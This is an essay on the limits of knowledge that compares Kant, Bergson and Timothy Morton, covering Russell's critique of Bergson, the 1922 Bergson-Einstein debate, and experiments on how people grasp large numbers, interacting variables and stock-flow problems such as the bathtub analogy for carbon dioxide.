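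Bergson claims that scientists already owe some of their greatest successes to this sort of effort. Galileo set a ball rolling down a slope and studied its motion for its own sake, whereas Aristotle had tried to explain motion through the fixed ideas of "high" and "low". Bergson says the infinitesimal calculus, to him one of the most powerful methods of investigation, also began as an attempt to follow a quantity while it is changing. Lorenz's three equations fit this description well because they give rates of change rather than a list of states. Bergson complains that scientists kept the symbols but forgot the insight behind them.

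### A habit or a boundary?

In *Matter and Memory*, Bergson accepts that Kant had shown speculative reason to be powerless, but rejects Kant's conclusion. He suggests that this may only be the weakness of an intellect "enslaved to certain necessities of bodily life". Our knowledge would then depend on "superficial and acquired habits" and not on the basic structure of the mind. Bergson thinks that things really do have extension and duration, but that the uniform space we can cut up anywhere is a diagram we lay over them in order to act on them.

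In the 1903 essay, Bergson adds that Kant took science to be one vast mathematical system and assumed that philosophers could only rearrange ready-made concepts. If that is all they can do, the opposed arguments of the Antinomies are like two photographs of one thing from opposite sides. Someone who had never seen grey could not imagine how black and white mix, but after seeing it they would easily understand why one person calls it a kind of white and another a kind of black.

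The word "acquired" matters here. A person can give up an acquired habit such as nail-biting, but if our preference for solids evolved over millions of years, our species acquired it, and an individual may be unable to give it up. Bergson says that it would be "chimerical" to try to escape the fundamental conditions of perceiving the outside world. He wants to remove only the conditions that serve action and not knowledge, so he needs a way to identify them. His best evidence is our experience of our own duration, but Kant had already allowed that people experience their own states in time, and had said that they know even themselves only as appearances.

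Bergson explains better than Kant why we should have such a limit. Kant thought nobody could say why humans sense things in space and time and not in some other way. Bergson's answer is that we think as we do because our ancestors had to handle things. This also gives him a reason to trust the intellect on the subject of matter. He argues that an intellect shaped by acting on matter, and by the way matter reacts, must have got something right about it. He therefore criticises evolutionary thinkers for "an excess of humility" in deciding that the essence of things was unknowable.

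### Russell goes to the cinema

Bertrand Russell published the best-known criticism of Bergson in 1912. *The Philosophy of Bergson* (Russell and Carr, 1914) reprints it with a reply by Herbert Wildon Carr, secretary of the Aristotelian Society in London.

Russell thinks Bergson's argument works only against a film with gaps in it. He says that a film with infinitely many frames between any two would represent continuous motion perfectly. Bergson had objected that nobody could make movement out of immobilities. Russell replies that a friendship consists of people, not of smaller friendships. In the same way, motion consists in a thing being in different places at different times, and there need not be any motion within a single instant.

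For example, a dropped ball falls about 5*t*² metres in *t* seconds, so it has fallen 5 metres after one second. In the next tenth of a second it falls 1.05 metres, an average of 10.5 metres a second. Over shorter intervals that also start at one second, the average is 10.05 for a hundredth of a second and 10.005 for a thousandth. As the interval shrinks, the average gets as close as we like to 10, and physicists call this limit the ball's speed at exactly one second. A photograph taken at that instant would not show the speed, but the ball's positions just before and after it determine the speed.

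Russell therefore seems right that Bergson made a mistake in reasoning. The fact that every frame is still doesn't imply that the series leaves out the motion. Real calculations are often closer to ordinary cinema. A climate model, for example, may calculate the state of the atmosphere only once every half-hour of simulated time, but modellers can check whether the gaps matter by halving the interval and comparing the results.

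Carr complained that Russell had only swapped one paradox for another. If we can pair every stride of Achilles with a step of the tortoise, and they have infinite time, how can we be sure that the tortoise will not overtake him? Bergson told the editor of *The Cambridge Magazine* that he found Carr's reply excellent, but this objection fails. As with Descartes's feet and fathoms, pairing the strides with the steps shows that there are equally many of each, not how long they are. Achilles's strides are longer, so after any equal number of steps he has gone further than the tortoise.

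Russell had never been to a cinema when he first read Bergson's comparison of the intellect to a cinematograph, so he went to one to test it. In *The Ultimate Constituents of Matter*, Russell (1917) reports that the comparison was "completely true", at least of how he thought as a mathematician. So he and Bergson agreed about how mathematicians represent change, but disagreed about whether this leaves anything out. A mathematical representation can include every fact about where an arrow is at a given time and how fast it is going. It leaves out what it is like to lift an arm, or to hear a note as the end of a tune, although this knowledge isn't needed to predict where an arrow will land.

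Russell's other main charge is that Bergson confuses knowing with what is known. A memory happens now, but the remembered event is in the past. If the two were the same, Russell says, the old bell tower of St Mark's in Venice, which had collapsed in 1902, would still exist inside his head. Carr answers that in intuition the knower and the known really are the same, because intuition is a living being's awareness of its own life. Russell could deny that such knowledge exists, but he could not call it a confusion. This is a fair reply about self-knowledge, though it makes it harder for Bergson to claim an intuition of anything else.

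### Was Bergson against the intellect?

Russell joked that, for Bergson, intellect was the misfortune of man, while instinct was at its best in "ants, bees, and Bergson". Vrahimis (2019), in *Russell Reads Bergson*, argues that Russell's attacks on his contemporaries helped set the tone for later analytic philosophers, who often described their movement as overcoming or eliminating its rivals. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Henri Bergson (1859-1941)*, Bergson's thought became marginal after the Second World War and attracted significant interest again only in the early twenty-first century.

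Bergson values the intellect more than Russell's caricature suggests. He holds that it gives us a faithful account of matter, or at least of one side of it, and that metaphysics cannot do without concepts or the other sciences. He even blames the decline of metaphysics in the later nineteenth century on philosophers' difficulty keeping up with specialised science. But Russell's criticism has some basis in Bergson's texts. The same essay that says metaphysics needs concepts also defines it as the science that "claims to dispense with symbols", and *Creative Evolution* denies that purely logical thought can present the true nature of life.

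Bergson thought the intellect understood inert matter well and living things badly. Biology provides a partial test of the second claim. In 1907 he wrote that it would be difficult to name a biological discovery made by pure reasoning. This was reasonable at the time, and strictly it may still be true, since biologists always start from some evidence. But in 1955 Francis Crick argued that cells must contain small "adaptor" molecules that carry the building blocks of proteins into place, and other scientists identified such molecules within a few years. Crick worked this out by thinking about shapes and chemical bonds, the kind of thinking Bergson expected to fail with living things.

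### Can anyone check an intuition?

Russell said there was no reason to think Bergson's picture of the universe true, though he was careful not to call it false. He pointed out that Bergson compares life to a bursting shell, a wave and a cavalry charge, and he thought such images could be neither proved nor disproved. Readers are free to like them, just as they are free to like Shakespeare's comparison of life to a walking shadow.

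Bergson demands long study of the facts before anyone trusts an intuition. He expects the new philosophy to be built by many thinkers and observers correcting one another, rather than by one genius working alone. He also thinks a good intuition will show its worth by settling old disputes, as he believed his account of movement had resolved Zeno's paradoxes.

These standards are demanding, but long study comes before the intuition and can't tell us whether it is right. If two people study the evolution of the eye for twenty years and reach opposite intuitions, more sympathy won't settle which of them is mistaken. They can correct each other only if they find a test they both accept. Intuition also isn't the only way to clear up old disputes, since Russell's account of motion resolves Zeno's paradoxes without it.

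The history of the calculus, Bergson's best example, illustrates the problem. Isaac Newton may well have begun by imagining quantities that flow, but other people came to rely on the method because they could repeat the calculations and compare the results with the movements of planets. Bergson grants that applying the method involves only symbols, but he says that metaphysics, which has no practical aim, can usually do without them. He therefore gives up the repeatable, checkable calculations that made the calculus convincing.

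### An ocean and an economy

Bergson concedes that we may be unable to sympathise in this way with anything except ourselves. To argue that we can still go further, he imagines a consciousness that knew the colour orange from the inside. It would feel itself to be between red and yellow, and might suspect a whole spectrum beyond them. Similarly, he thinks, people who enter fully into their own duration will feel that it is one of many. They can then work downwards to the rapid, repetitive rhythms of matter, or upwards to durations more concentrated than their own.

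It is hard to see how intuition would help someone understand an ocean. Water that sinks in the North Atlantic may take about a thousand years to return to the surface. After decades of work, an oceanographer may have a strong feeling for where the water will go next, which may suggest good ideas. But Carr defended intuition by saying that the knower and the known are the same, and the oceanographer is separate from the ocean. The feeling is a guess, which can be trusted when floats and measurements of salt and temperature confirm it.

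Sympathy seems more useful for understanding an economy, which consists largely of the actions of people, who do have an inner life. But somebody still has to add up their spending to find its combined effect. We can sympathise with a shopkeeper who expects a bad year and decides to save more, and perhaps with millions of such people if they are all in much the same position. Each of them feels that saving will make them safer, and for any one of them alone it probably would. But when they all spend less, the shops take less money, employers cut wages and jobs, and households may end up saving no more than before.

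## Do Kant, Bergson and Morton place the limit in the mind or in things?

Kant put the main limit on knowledge in the human mind, Bergson put it in habits that the mind acquired, and Morton puts it in things. Morton makes the comparison with Kant throughout *Hyperobjects*, but Bergson doesn't appear in the book's index, so any comparison of Bergson with Morton on the limits of knowledge is a reconstruction. The index does list Alfred North Whitehead and Gilles Deleuze, two later philosophers of process whom Morton criticises, and Deleuze wrote a book about Bergson.

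A few writers have brought Bergson and object-oriented ontology together for other purposes. Kasah (2023), in *Lovelessness and Love*, a master's thesis at the University of Sydney, uses Bergson and the philosopher Simone Weil to challenge object-oriented ontology, but mainly on how to live and love while people are changing the whole planet. In *Bergson(-ism) Remembered* (Westmoreland and Karas, 2016), a round-table discussion, Suzanne Guerlac argues that Bergson came to extend duration from living beings to the whole material universe, which she sees as a basis for ecological politics. The blog post *subjects objects together or apart* (2010) counts Bergson among the "relational" thinkers and notes that they and the object-oriented philosophers both refuse to divide the world into subjects and objects. It calls one remaining difference, over how strongly to resist talk of "subjects", more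 tactical than foundational. The two groups' disagreement over whether reality flows seems much deeper.

| | Kant | Bergson | Morton |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Where does the limit come from? | The way human beings have to sense things | Habits of an intellect that evolved for action | A gap in every thing between what it is and how it appears |
| Does it grow with size? | Not for things in themselves, but yes for taking in a whole at once | No, it depends on movement | No, but size makes it easier to notice |
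| Can anyone overcome it? | No human being can | Partly, through intuition | No, and neither can the thing itself |
| What is partial knowledge knowledge of? | Appearances, which are the proper subject of science | Real things, seen from outside and as if at rest | The ways a thing appears to other things |

Only Kant's limit on taking in a whole at once makes size itself the obstacle.

### Trillions of finitudes

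Morton accepts Kant's claim that nobody perceives a raindrop as it is in itself, but thinks Kant was wrong to apply this limit only to human beings. In Morton's view, all things have only limited access to one another, including the raindrop and the roof it lands on, so the universe contains "trillions of finitudes, as many as there are things".

Morton thinks the roof misses what the raindrop really is, just as a person does. Bergson would disagree that the roof misses anything, because he thought that only living bodies select among the influences that reach them. Kant would say that we can study how raindrops wear away roofs, since both are appearances, but that we have no idea what relations hold between things in themselves.

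Morton says that discoveries made around 1900 confirmed Kant's gap, and gives three examples. Husserl noticed that nobody sees the far side of a coin as the far side. Einstein's theory implies that we can think about some regions of space and time that we cannot perceive. Max Planck found that energy comes in separate packets, and according to the quantum theory that grew out of this, nobody can measure a particle's exact position and momentum at the same time.

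A Kantian would deny that any of these is Kant's gap. Harman points out in *Michael Polanyi and Object-Oriented Ontology* that Husserl thought the idea of a thing in itself was absurd. Light from many places that we can't see now will reach us if we wait. The quantum limit depends on mass, whereas for Kant an electron and a raindrop are equally unknown in themselves. If physicists locate an electron to within the width of an atom, they can't know its speed to better than about 580 kilometres a second. For a raindrop two millimetres across, located just as precisely, the figure is about a tenth of a billionth of a billionth of a metre a second.

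A Kantian would also ask what entitles Morton to extend the gap to things like roofs. Kant reached his conclusion by examining how human beings sense things, and a roof doesn't sense anything. Kant also thought that we could count only appearances, but anyone who says there are trillions of things, each with its own hidden reality, claims to know a good deal about things in themselves, including roughly how many there are.

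Morton has a reasonable reply to part of this. If we know nothing about things in themselves, we don't know that only human beings face the gap. But this shows only that Kant can't rule out extending his insight beyond human beings, and Morton needs much more than that. Morton treats the extension as a small step, writing that it is "all we need to do."

A more modest version, that every instrument registers only some of what is there, is easy to check. But one instrument often picks up what another misses, so this doesn't show that there is a hidden reality nothing can reach.

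### Was Kant's revolution backwards?

Kant compared his own theory to that of Copernicus. Astronomers had struggled to explain the motions of the stars while assuming that the stars revolved around the observer, so Copernicus tried assuming that the observer moved. Kant likewise proposed that objects have to conform to our way of knowing them, instead of our knowledge conforming to objects.

The French philosopher Quentin Meillassoux thinks Kant put the human knower back at the centre after Copernicus had moved human beings out of it. Morton reports that Meillassoux calls this a "Ptolemaic counterrevolution", after the ancient astronomer who placed the Earth at the centre of the universe. Meillassoux objects more broadly to "correlationism", the view that we have access only to the relation between thinking and being, never to either alone.

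Meillassoux's main argument concerns events that happened before anyone existed to experience them. Half of the uranium-238 in a crystal turns into lead in about 4.5 billion years. So if a crystal started out without lead and now contains equal numbers of the two kinds of atom, it formed about 4.5 billion years ago. Scientists who say this mean that the crystal formed long before there were any minds. Meillassoux thinks correlationists have to add "for us", which undermines the claim that the crystal formed when nobody was there.

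A Kantian can first reply that the comparison with Copernicus is about a way of explaining things, not about who is in the centre. Copernicus explained an apparent motion by something about the observer, and Kant did the same with space and time. The Kantian can also reply that the lead in the crystal provides the chain of possible experience that Kant required for a past event to be real.

Meillassoux could ask how there can have been any time before minds existed, if time belongs to our way of sensing. The Kantian has to reply that this is a question about things in themselves, which nobody can answer. That is consistent, but it means that a Kantian who can say exactly when the crystal formed cannot say what was happening then, independently of how it would have appeared. No measurement will settle whether this reply is modest or evasive, because both sides accept the date. The argument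 works as well for a single crystal as for a planet, so it doesn't depend on size.

Morton borrows Meillassoux's phrase about the counter-revolution but makes a different complaint. Meillassoux objects that Kant confined knowledge within human finitude, and he thinks mathematics can get us out. Morton accepts finitude but objects to the "privileged transcendental sphere" from which the human mind supposedly judges everything else. In Morton's account, Kant's faculties float, "at least metaphorically", beyond the edge of the universe. Morton argues that Meillassoux keeps this privilege by making human thought the only thing that can finally know reality. Morton sees mathematics as just a way for the mind to get used to things, and credits Einstein with continuing Copernicus's work by showing that time and space emerge from objects.

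This description seems unfair to Kant. He uses "transcendental" for whatever concerns the conditions of knowledge and "transcendent" for what lies beyond experience. He denies that anyone can survey the universe as a whole, so he would have rejected Queen Mab's tour of time as firmly as Morton does.

They still differ over what someone on the inside can know. Kant thinks we can be sure, without surveying all events, that every event we experience will have a cause, because we could not otherwise experience it as an event. Morton replies that people make such judgements "inside an object". That is true in the sense that Kant made his judgement in a particular place, but where he made it doesn't tell us whether it is correct.

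### Is a process an object?

Bergson thought that reality flows and that the intellect falsifies it by dividing it into still images. Morton holds nearly the opposite view, that a process "just is a real object", but one with more dimensions than we can see. Morton says that someone with enough dimensions could see global warming "as a static object". On this view, the flowing and oozing metaphors popular in the "new materialism", a school that treats matter as active, result from the limits of our perception. *Henri Bergson and New Materialism* notes that members of the school name Bergson as a key influence, so the criticism applies to him indirectly.

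The simplest illustration is a ball thrown straight up at 10 metres a second. Its height after *t* seconds is about 10*t* − 5*t*² metres, so it reaches 5 metres after one second and lands after two. Someone watching sees the ball move, but a graph of its height against time is a motionless arch. Morton would say that the watcher sees the arch one slice at a time and mistakes the slicing for a flow.

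Morton finds a more vivid example in *Manufactured Landscapes*, a film about the photographer Edward Burtynsky. It begins with the camera moving through an enormous Chinese factory, and the viewer has no idea when the shot will end or how big the factory is. The whole building is there from the beginning, and the sense of something unfolding comes from the camera's movement.

Bergson could accept this about the factory but deny that time is like it. In *Creative Evolution*, he says that someone who wants a glass of sugared water has to wait for the sugar to dissolve. Nobody can skip to the dissolved sugar the way a camera operator can skip to the far end of the factory. He would say the arch shows the ball's finished path, which we can draw only after the ball has landed or by assuming we know how it will move.

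Each side accuses the other of thinking like a film. Bergson used the film projector as his model of how the intellect goes wrong. Morton calls the process philosophers "cinematic" because they treat time as a liquid in which pictures melt and flow, which still makes time a container. This criticism may be fair to others, but it hardly applies to Bergson, who saw duration as the changing itself rather than a container for it.

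Morton's high-dimensional observer also raises a problem, because Morton says that nobody can stand outside time and see everything, but then describes global warming as it would look to somebody who could. Morton might answer that this observer would be inside some still larger object and would see only another appearance. But then the static object is an appearance too, and Morton has no reason to prefer it to the flow.

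Other process philosophers object that object-oriented ontology takes objects for granted and doesn't explain how they came to exist. The objection applies quite well to global warming. An arch can represent the flight of a ball after someone has thrown it, but the interesting thing about global warming is how people started it.

A sound recording by the artist Felix Hess suggests that the dispute is partly about timescales. Hess fixed microphones to the window of a New York apartment, recorded for five days and nights, and sped up the result 360 times. Five days then last 20 minutes, and a pressure wave that takes five seconds to pass becomes a hum of 72 vibrations a second. Morton says the listener hears the air over the Atlantic, a gigantic thing made audible. Bergson might equally say the listener has condensed thousands of movements into one quality. Both descriptions fit, and we can't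 tell from either whether the air is really a thing or a movement.

### Bergson meets Einstein

Einstein heard Bergson's side of this in person. According to *Einstein, Bergson, and the Experiment that Failed* (Canales, 2005), they met on 6 April 1922 at the Société française de philosophie in Paris to discuss relativity. Bergson began the exchange, which is available in English as *Remarks on the Theory of Relativity* (Bergson, 2020), by saying that he had come only to listen.

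They disagreed about what it means for two events to happen at the same time. Suppose two clocks are 300,000 kilometres apart, about the distance light travels in a second, and someone halfway between them sends a flash to both. For anyone at rest relative to the clocks, the flash reaches both at once. For a traveller moving along the line between them at half the speed of light, one clock moves toward the flash and the other moves away from it, so the flash reaches one first. Under Einstein's theory, the difference is about 0.58 seconds, and neither observer is wrong.

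Bergson had no objection to this as physics, but thought it relied on a simpler kind of simultaneity. When we see two flashes together, we take them in with one act of attention that is also two, much as a trained ear can hear either the whole orchestra or the separate instruments. Bergson said nobody would buy a clock just to compare it with another clock. We use clocks to time other events, which requires this same ability, because we have to perceive the clock's hand and the event together.

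Einstein's supporters could say that this works only for events that are close together. Bergson asked what counts as close. He imagined intelligent microbes who would find the gap between an event and the clock beside it enormous. They would insist on tiny clocks of their own and tell Einstein, "We are more Einsteinian than you". A superhuman with giant vision, by contrast, could see two very distant events as simultaneous, as we do nearby ones.

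The microbes are right, but this doesn't weaken Einstein's argument, because the disagreement between observers shrinks in proportion to the distance between the events. For an event one millimetre from its clock, even the traveller at half the speed of light would be out by only about two trillionths of a second, and for events in the same place there is no disagreement. The giant is less convincing, because better eyesight doesn't remove the problem. A giant with a brain one light-second across would need at least half a second to combine signals from both sides of it, and a second giant drifting past could still disagree with the first about which event came first.

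In a brief reply, Einstein said that people first notice that they perceive things at the same time, and then assume that the things themselves happen at the same time. Light is so fast that this assumption caused no trouble for centuries. He concluded that "there is no time of the philosopher", only a psychological time that differs from the physicist's.

The psychologist Henri Piéron then described laboratory results showing that people can clearly see a faint light as coming on after a bright one, even when it came on a few hundredths of a second earlier. Bergson agreed that our sense of simultaneity is imprecise, but said that Piéron still had to rely on it to read his instruments. This is only partly true, because the instruments left marks on a moving surface. Somebody has to see whether two marks line up, but they can take as long as they need.

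The dispute was about whether the universe has a single present. If it does, an event anywhere is either happening now or not. If Einstein is right, the answer depends on the observer's motion, and the disagreement between observers grows with distance. Two observers who pass each other at 30 kilometres a second, about the speed of the Earth around the Sun, could disagree by up to about four millionths of a second about the timing of events on opposite sides of the Earth. For events on opposite sides of the Milky Way, they could disagree by ten years. This limit grows with size, and it comes from neither Kant's forms of sensing nor Bergson's habits. The Earth's climate is too small for it to make a practical difference.

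### Can anyone test these views?

Part of Bergson's position turned out to be testable. He told Einstein that a single time for all people and things was a hypothesis, but a well-founded one, and that the other times in relativity could not claim "the same degree of reality". In 1971, Joseph Hafele and Richard Keating flew atomic clocks around the world on airliners and compared them with clocks in Washington. The clocks lost about 59 billionths of a second flying east and gained about 273 billionths flying west, close to the predictions of Einstein's theory.

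The travelling clocks ended up beside the others, so one person could compare them in a single act of attention, which is Bergson's own standard. To defend the idea of a single time for everyone, Bergson would have to say that a passenger's experience keeps pace with people on the ground and not with the clocks in the cabin, or even with the passenger's own heartbeat, which seems hard to believe.

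The experiment refutes neither Bergson's more basic claim, that time really passes, nor Morton's claim that a process is a static object. Morton says the future exists even if nobody can predict it, whereas Bergson thinks it does not exist yet. Relativity makes Bergson's view more awkward, because without a universal present it is hard to say where the future begins. But both views imply the same reading on every clock, and Bergson's supporters can say that there is a true present that no instrument detects.

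### A century of temperature

All three accounts apply to the graph of global temperature in Morton's book, which uses figures from NASA's Goddard Institute. To make such a graph, researchers compare each weather station's temperature with its own average over a fixed period, so a cold mountain and a warm valley can both be half a degree above normal. They then combine the differences, weighted by area, into one number for each year. The line zigzags upwards, and the 2010s are about a degree warmer than the 1910s.

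Kant would treat this as ordinary knowledge of appearances. He would advise an inquirer to look for the cause of each rise and fall and to keep extending the record without expecting to complete it.

Bergson would see a hundred or so snapshots. The warming was more like a flow, since it went on during the years as well as between them, and the oceans carried heat from one year into the next. He would want the inquirer to get to know one changing thing, perhaps a glacier. Gilding (2025), in *Slow Violence, Bergsonian Time and Climate Change*, discusses a book in which the artist Corinne Vionnet collects twelve postcard views of the Rhône Glacier, taken from the same angle over more than a century. Gilding argues that as the reader turns the pages, the pictures run into one another like the notes of a tune. The shrinking is easier to feel this way than on a graph, but the photographs are still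 snapshots, and by Bergson's own account the reader supplies the movement.

Morton would say that the line is a trace of something that was there all along, even when nobody noticed it. As Morton puts it, "Global warming doesn't go golfing at the weekend." On this view, the inquirer should look for other traces, in crops or the behaviour of birds, without mistaking any of them for global warming itself.

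Surface warming seemed to slow after 1998, and the years that followed show how this advice works in practice. In NASA's figures, 2012 was less than a tenth of a degree warmer than 1998, but about a quarter of a degree warmer than 1999. Bergson's warning against mistaking two stills for the movement would have helped anyone who drew conclusions from the first comparison, though a statistician would have said the same. Morton would rightly have insisted that global warming had not gone away. But Kant's advice to look for causes was the most helpful, because it leads us to ask where the heat went, and measurements from floating instruments showed that the oceans had kept warming.

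Their advice differs most about future years. Kant would calculate them from their causes, as astronomers calculate eclipses. Bergson would allow this for the air and the water, but not for what people will decide. Climate modellers run the same equations several times with different assumptions about how much coal people will burn. Westmoreland and Karas quote a passage from Bergson's last major book in which he complains that people do not sufficiently realise that "their future is in their own hands". For Morton, the coming century is already part of the object, including whatever people will do about it, but this doesn't help anyone who has to decide whether to close a coal mine.

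## What do experiments show about thinking of very large things?

Kant said that a visitor to the pyramids loses the lowest tiers from mind before taking in the top, and Morton says that nobody can count to a hundred thousand. Neither writer tested these claims about the human mind with experiments. Psychologists have since asked people to place a million on a number line, interpret graphs with five variables and say what makes a bathtub overflow. Many people do badly, including academics and graduate students. But they also do badly when thinking about small things, and a little teaching or a better diagram makes some of their mistakes rarer.

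### Where does a million go?

On a line one metre long, with one thousand at the left end and one billion at the right, one million belongs about one millimetre from the left. The line covers a range of 999,999,000, and one million is 999,000 above the left end, or about a thousandth of the way along. The middle of the line is about 500 million.

In 2013, the psychologist David Landy and colleagues tested adult Americans on lines like this in two experiments that Nautilus describes. About half of the participants did fairly well. Another 35 per cent, approximately, put one million near the middle and spaced the other numbers evenly on each side of it.

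This group seems to treat "thousand, million, billion" as equal steps, like "one, two, three", rather than thinking in ratios. A ratio scale would also put a million in the middle, since a million is a thousand thousands and a billion is a thousand millions. But it would put ten million two thirds of the way along, and people who space the numbers evenly on each side of a million put ten million less than half a centimetre past the middle.

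The mistake may also affect political judgment. When Landy's team asked people to evaluate imaginary political plans, those who had put a million near the middle of the line tended to be more optimistic about plans that would achieve very little. Someone who feels that a million is about half a billion might expect a few million dollars to pay off much of a billion-dollar debt.

Nautilus notes that the samples were not large, and later experiments found jumps around words like "million" in more people's answers than the 35 per cent would suggest. Adults place numbers quite accurately on a line from 0 to 1,000, so the failure does depend on size. Landy found the mistakes less striking than the fact "that people succeed at all".

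In *The Challenge of Comprehending Very Large Numbers*, Bizer, Soroka and Gasparovic (2019) asked people how many trash cans it would take to hold various quantities of marbles, from 20,000 to 4 billion. A 120-litre can holds about 36,000 marbles 16 millimetres across, so the smallest quantity would fit in one can and the largest would need about 110,000 cans. Participants gave different answers for different orders of magnitude, but not for different values within the same one. One billion and four billion marbles would get much the same answer, although four billion need four times as many cans.

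These results are from a conference poster, and the task also depends on knowing roughly how many marbles fit in a can. The results of the two experiments may differ because a number line shows both ends of the range at once. Landy's participants could compare 200 million with 400 million by eye, whereas a person thinking about cans has nothing to compare a billion with.

### A metre for every century

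People can get better at thinking about very large things. In *Dealing with Big Numbers* (2017), Ilyse Resnick and colleagues taught people about very long times and very large distances by "hierarchical alignment", lining up a familiar scale with a slightly bigger one, then that one with an even bigger one.

Five lines, each a metre long, could show the age of the Earth. The first covers 100 years. The second covers 10,000 years, so the first line fits into its last centimetre. The third covers a million years and the fourth 100 million, and each again has the previous line as its last centimetre. The fifth covers the Earth's 4.5 billion years, and the fourth line takes up its last 2.2 centimetres. Without the lines in between, the learner would have to find a century on the fifth line, where it is 22 nanometres long and far too small to see.

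The lessons improved people's estimates of times and distances, and the improvement carried over to numbers. As with Kant's chain of measures, people can estimate a size correctly without picturing it. Someone who correctly estimates the age of the dinosaurs may have remembered a few landmarks and worked out the rest, which is enough for most purposes in geology.

### Four things at once

Very long times and very large numbers can be simple, like the rule for 100,000. Complexity is a separate problem because it requires a person to keep several things in mind at once.

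In 1956 the psychologist George Miller suggested that people can hold about seven items in short-term memory, though he seems to have meant the number partly as a rhetorical device. *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (Cowan, 2001) reviewed the experiments of the following decades and concluded that the real limit is three to five. In one of them, George Sperling flashed a grid of up to twelve letters for a twentieth of a second. People could report only about four letters. But if a tone immediately afterwards indicated which row to report, they could name most of the letters in that row, whichever row it was, so they had briefly seen more letters than they could hold in memory.

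Cowan counts "chunks", which are groups of ideas with strong links to one another and much weaker links to anything else the person is thinking about. Most people can't remember the letters "fbicbsibmirs" one by one. But an American who notices FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS in them has only four chunks to remember, and can then spell out all twelve letters.

The limit of four chunks is disputed. Researchers see it only when they prevent people from forming bigger chunks, and Cowan lists seven opposing views, including that short-term memory is limited by time and that each kind of material has its own limit. *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* (Morra, Patella and Muscella, 2024) reports five experiments comparing Cowan's four units with another model's seven, and raises the possibility that the answer depends on what one counts. The difference hardly matters for something like the atmosphere, which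 has millions of variables.

Holding a whole in mind requires holding both its parts and the relations between them, so it matters which of these working memory limits. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, gave people lists of words and then tested them on one word chosen at random. They made more mistakes with longer lists, but they mostly chose another word from the same list and very rarely one that had not been there. They still knew which words they had seen, but not which word went where. Oberauer concludes that the limit applies to temporary links, which would make it a limit on the relations that turn a list into a whole.

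### Fresh cakes and frozen cakes

In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), Graeme Halford, Rosemary Baker and colleagues tested how many variables people can relate at once. They needed problems that people couldn't break into smaller ones, so they used statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on the others.

A later version of the task uses cakes. Suppose customers rate fresh chocolate cake 9 and frozen chocolate cake 5, but fresh carrot cake 7 and frozen carrot cake 6. Freshness adds 4 points for chocolate and 1 point for carrot, and this 3-point difference is a two-way interaction. If the difference shrinks to 1 point when the cakes have icing, there is a three-way interaction. A fourth variable, such as price, could change the effect of the icing, and a fifth could change the effect of the price.

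Thirty academics completed sentences describing graphs of the kind of data they were used to interpreting. According to the press release *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), they were significantly less accurate with four-way interactions than with three-way ones, and did no better than chance with five-way ones. Afterwards, participants said things like "I kept losing information".

Thirty people is a small sample. The academics may also have struggled partly with the amount of material, because if each variable has two values, each new variable doubles the number of quantities on the graph. A two-way interaction involves four quantities and a five-way interaction involves 32. Halford's team could reply that the quantities have to be related to one another, and that a list of 32 unrelated prices would not have confused anyone in the same way.

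Some students may be able to prepare for such problems. *Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration* tested 86 students on the cake version. About half had first made up analogies between very different things, while the others had only evaluated them. The paper reports that making up analogies helps people combine relations. But the problems stopped at four-way interactions, so the study is not evidence that anyone can learn to manage five.

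The five-way problem is easy with pencil and paper. Sixteen subtractions turn the 32 ratings into 16 differences, eight more turn those into eight differences between differences, and further rounds of four, two and one leave a single number. That makes 31 subtractions, each of which a ten-year-old could do. Leibniz would have called this blind thinking, because the person who does the last subtraction no longer has the cakes in mind.

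### What chunking costs

The other way around the limit is to group items into chunks. The press release gives the example of a baker who treats "cream butter, sugar and egg together" as a single step. Experts in any field do this routinely, and it is probably how a climatologist can think about a monsoon without thinking about each wind in it.

Someone who treats several things as one chunk cannot also see how they are related. Halford has used speed as an example. A driver who glances at the speedometer has one number to think about, although speed is a relation between distance and time. This usually does no harm, but suppose the driver covers 60 kilometres at 30 kilometres an hour and another 60 at 60 kilometres an hour. Anyone who treats the two speeds as simple quantities will say that the average was 45. It was 40, because the first half took two hours and the second took one, making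 120 kilometres in three hours. To get this right, people have to unpack the chunk into distance and time again.

A global average temperature is also a chunk. It rises by one degree whether the whole world warms by one degree or half of it warms by two and the other half stays the same. The difference would matter a great deal to a farmer in the half that warmed.

People under pressure may simplify without realising it. In a news release from the University of Queensland (2005), Halford warns that an overloaded worker may simplify a task by leaving out something important, and so make the wrong decision. The danger is greatest when time is short or the circumstances are unusual, as is often the case in a heatwave or a flood.

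### The bathtub

The best-known experiment on how people think about the climate involves only two flows, the emission of carbon dioxide into the air and its removal. In *Understanding Public Complacency About Climate Change*, Sterman and Booth Sweeney (2007) gave 212 graduate students at MIT a short description of how emissions affect the carbon dioxide in the air, and a graph in which it rises for some time and then levels off. The students, most of whom had a background in science, engineering, mathematics or economics, had to sketch what would happen to both flows.

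About 84 per cent drew paths that could not produce the graph. Nearly two thirds thought the amount in the air could level off while emissions still exceeded removal. Sterman and Booth Sweeney compare this to thinking a bathtub will never overflow even though water runs in faster than it drains.

At the time, emissions were about twice as large as removal. This is like a bath that contains 100 litres, with a tap that adds 10 litres a minute and a drain that removes 5. The table shows what happens if someone immediately changes the tap's flow and leaves the drain alone.

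| Tap, in litres a minute | Water after 10 minutes | Water after 20 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 (no change) | 150 litres | 200 litres |
| 7 | 120 litres | 140 litres |
| 5 | 100 litres | 100 litres |
| 4 | 90 litres | 80 litres |

If someone turns the tap down from 10 litres a minute to 7, the water keeps rising because the drain removes only 5. It stops rising only when the tap matches the drain. If the tap is turned down steadily from 10 to 5 over ten minutes, an average of 7.5 litres a minute runs in, so the bath gains 25 litres. The level then stays at 125 litres instead of returning to the original 100.

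The students seem to have assumed that the water level should rise and fall with the flow from the tap. They thought that if the carbon dioxide levels off, emissions must level off too. People make the same mistake about government finances. The US national debt keeps growing until there is no deficit at all, but it is natural to think that a smaller deficit would mean a smaller debt, because both have grown enormously since 1950.

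A real drain speeds up as the water gets deeper, just as oceans and plants take up more carbon dioxide when there is more of it in the air. If the drain removes a twentieth of the water each minute, a bath filling at 10 litres a minute levels off at 200 litres, when 10 litres a minute are also running out. So a student who expects steady emissions to eventually produce a steady level isn't necessarily confused. But the students who thought the level could hold steady with more going in than coming out were still wrong, since no drain makes that possible.

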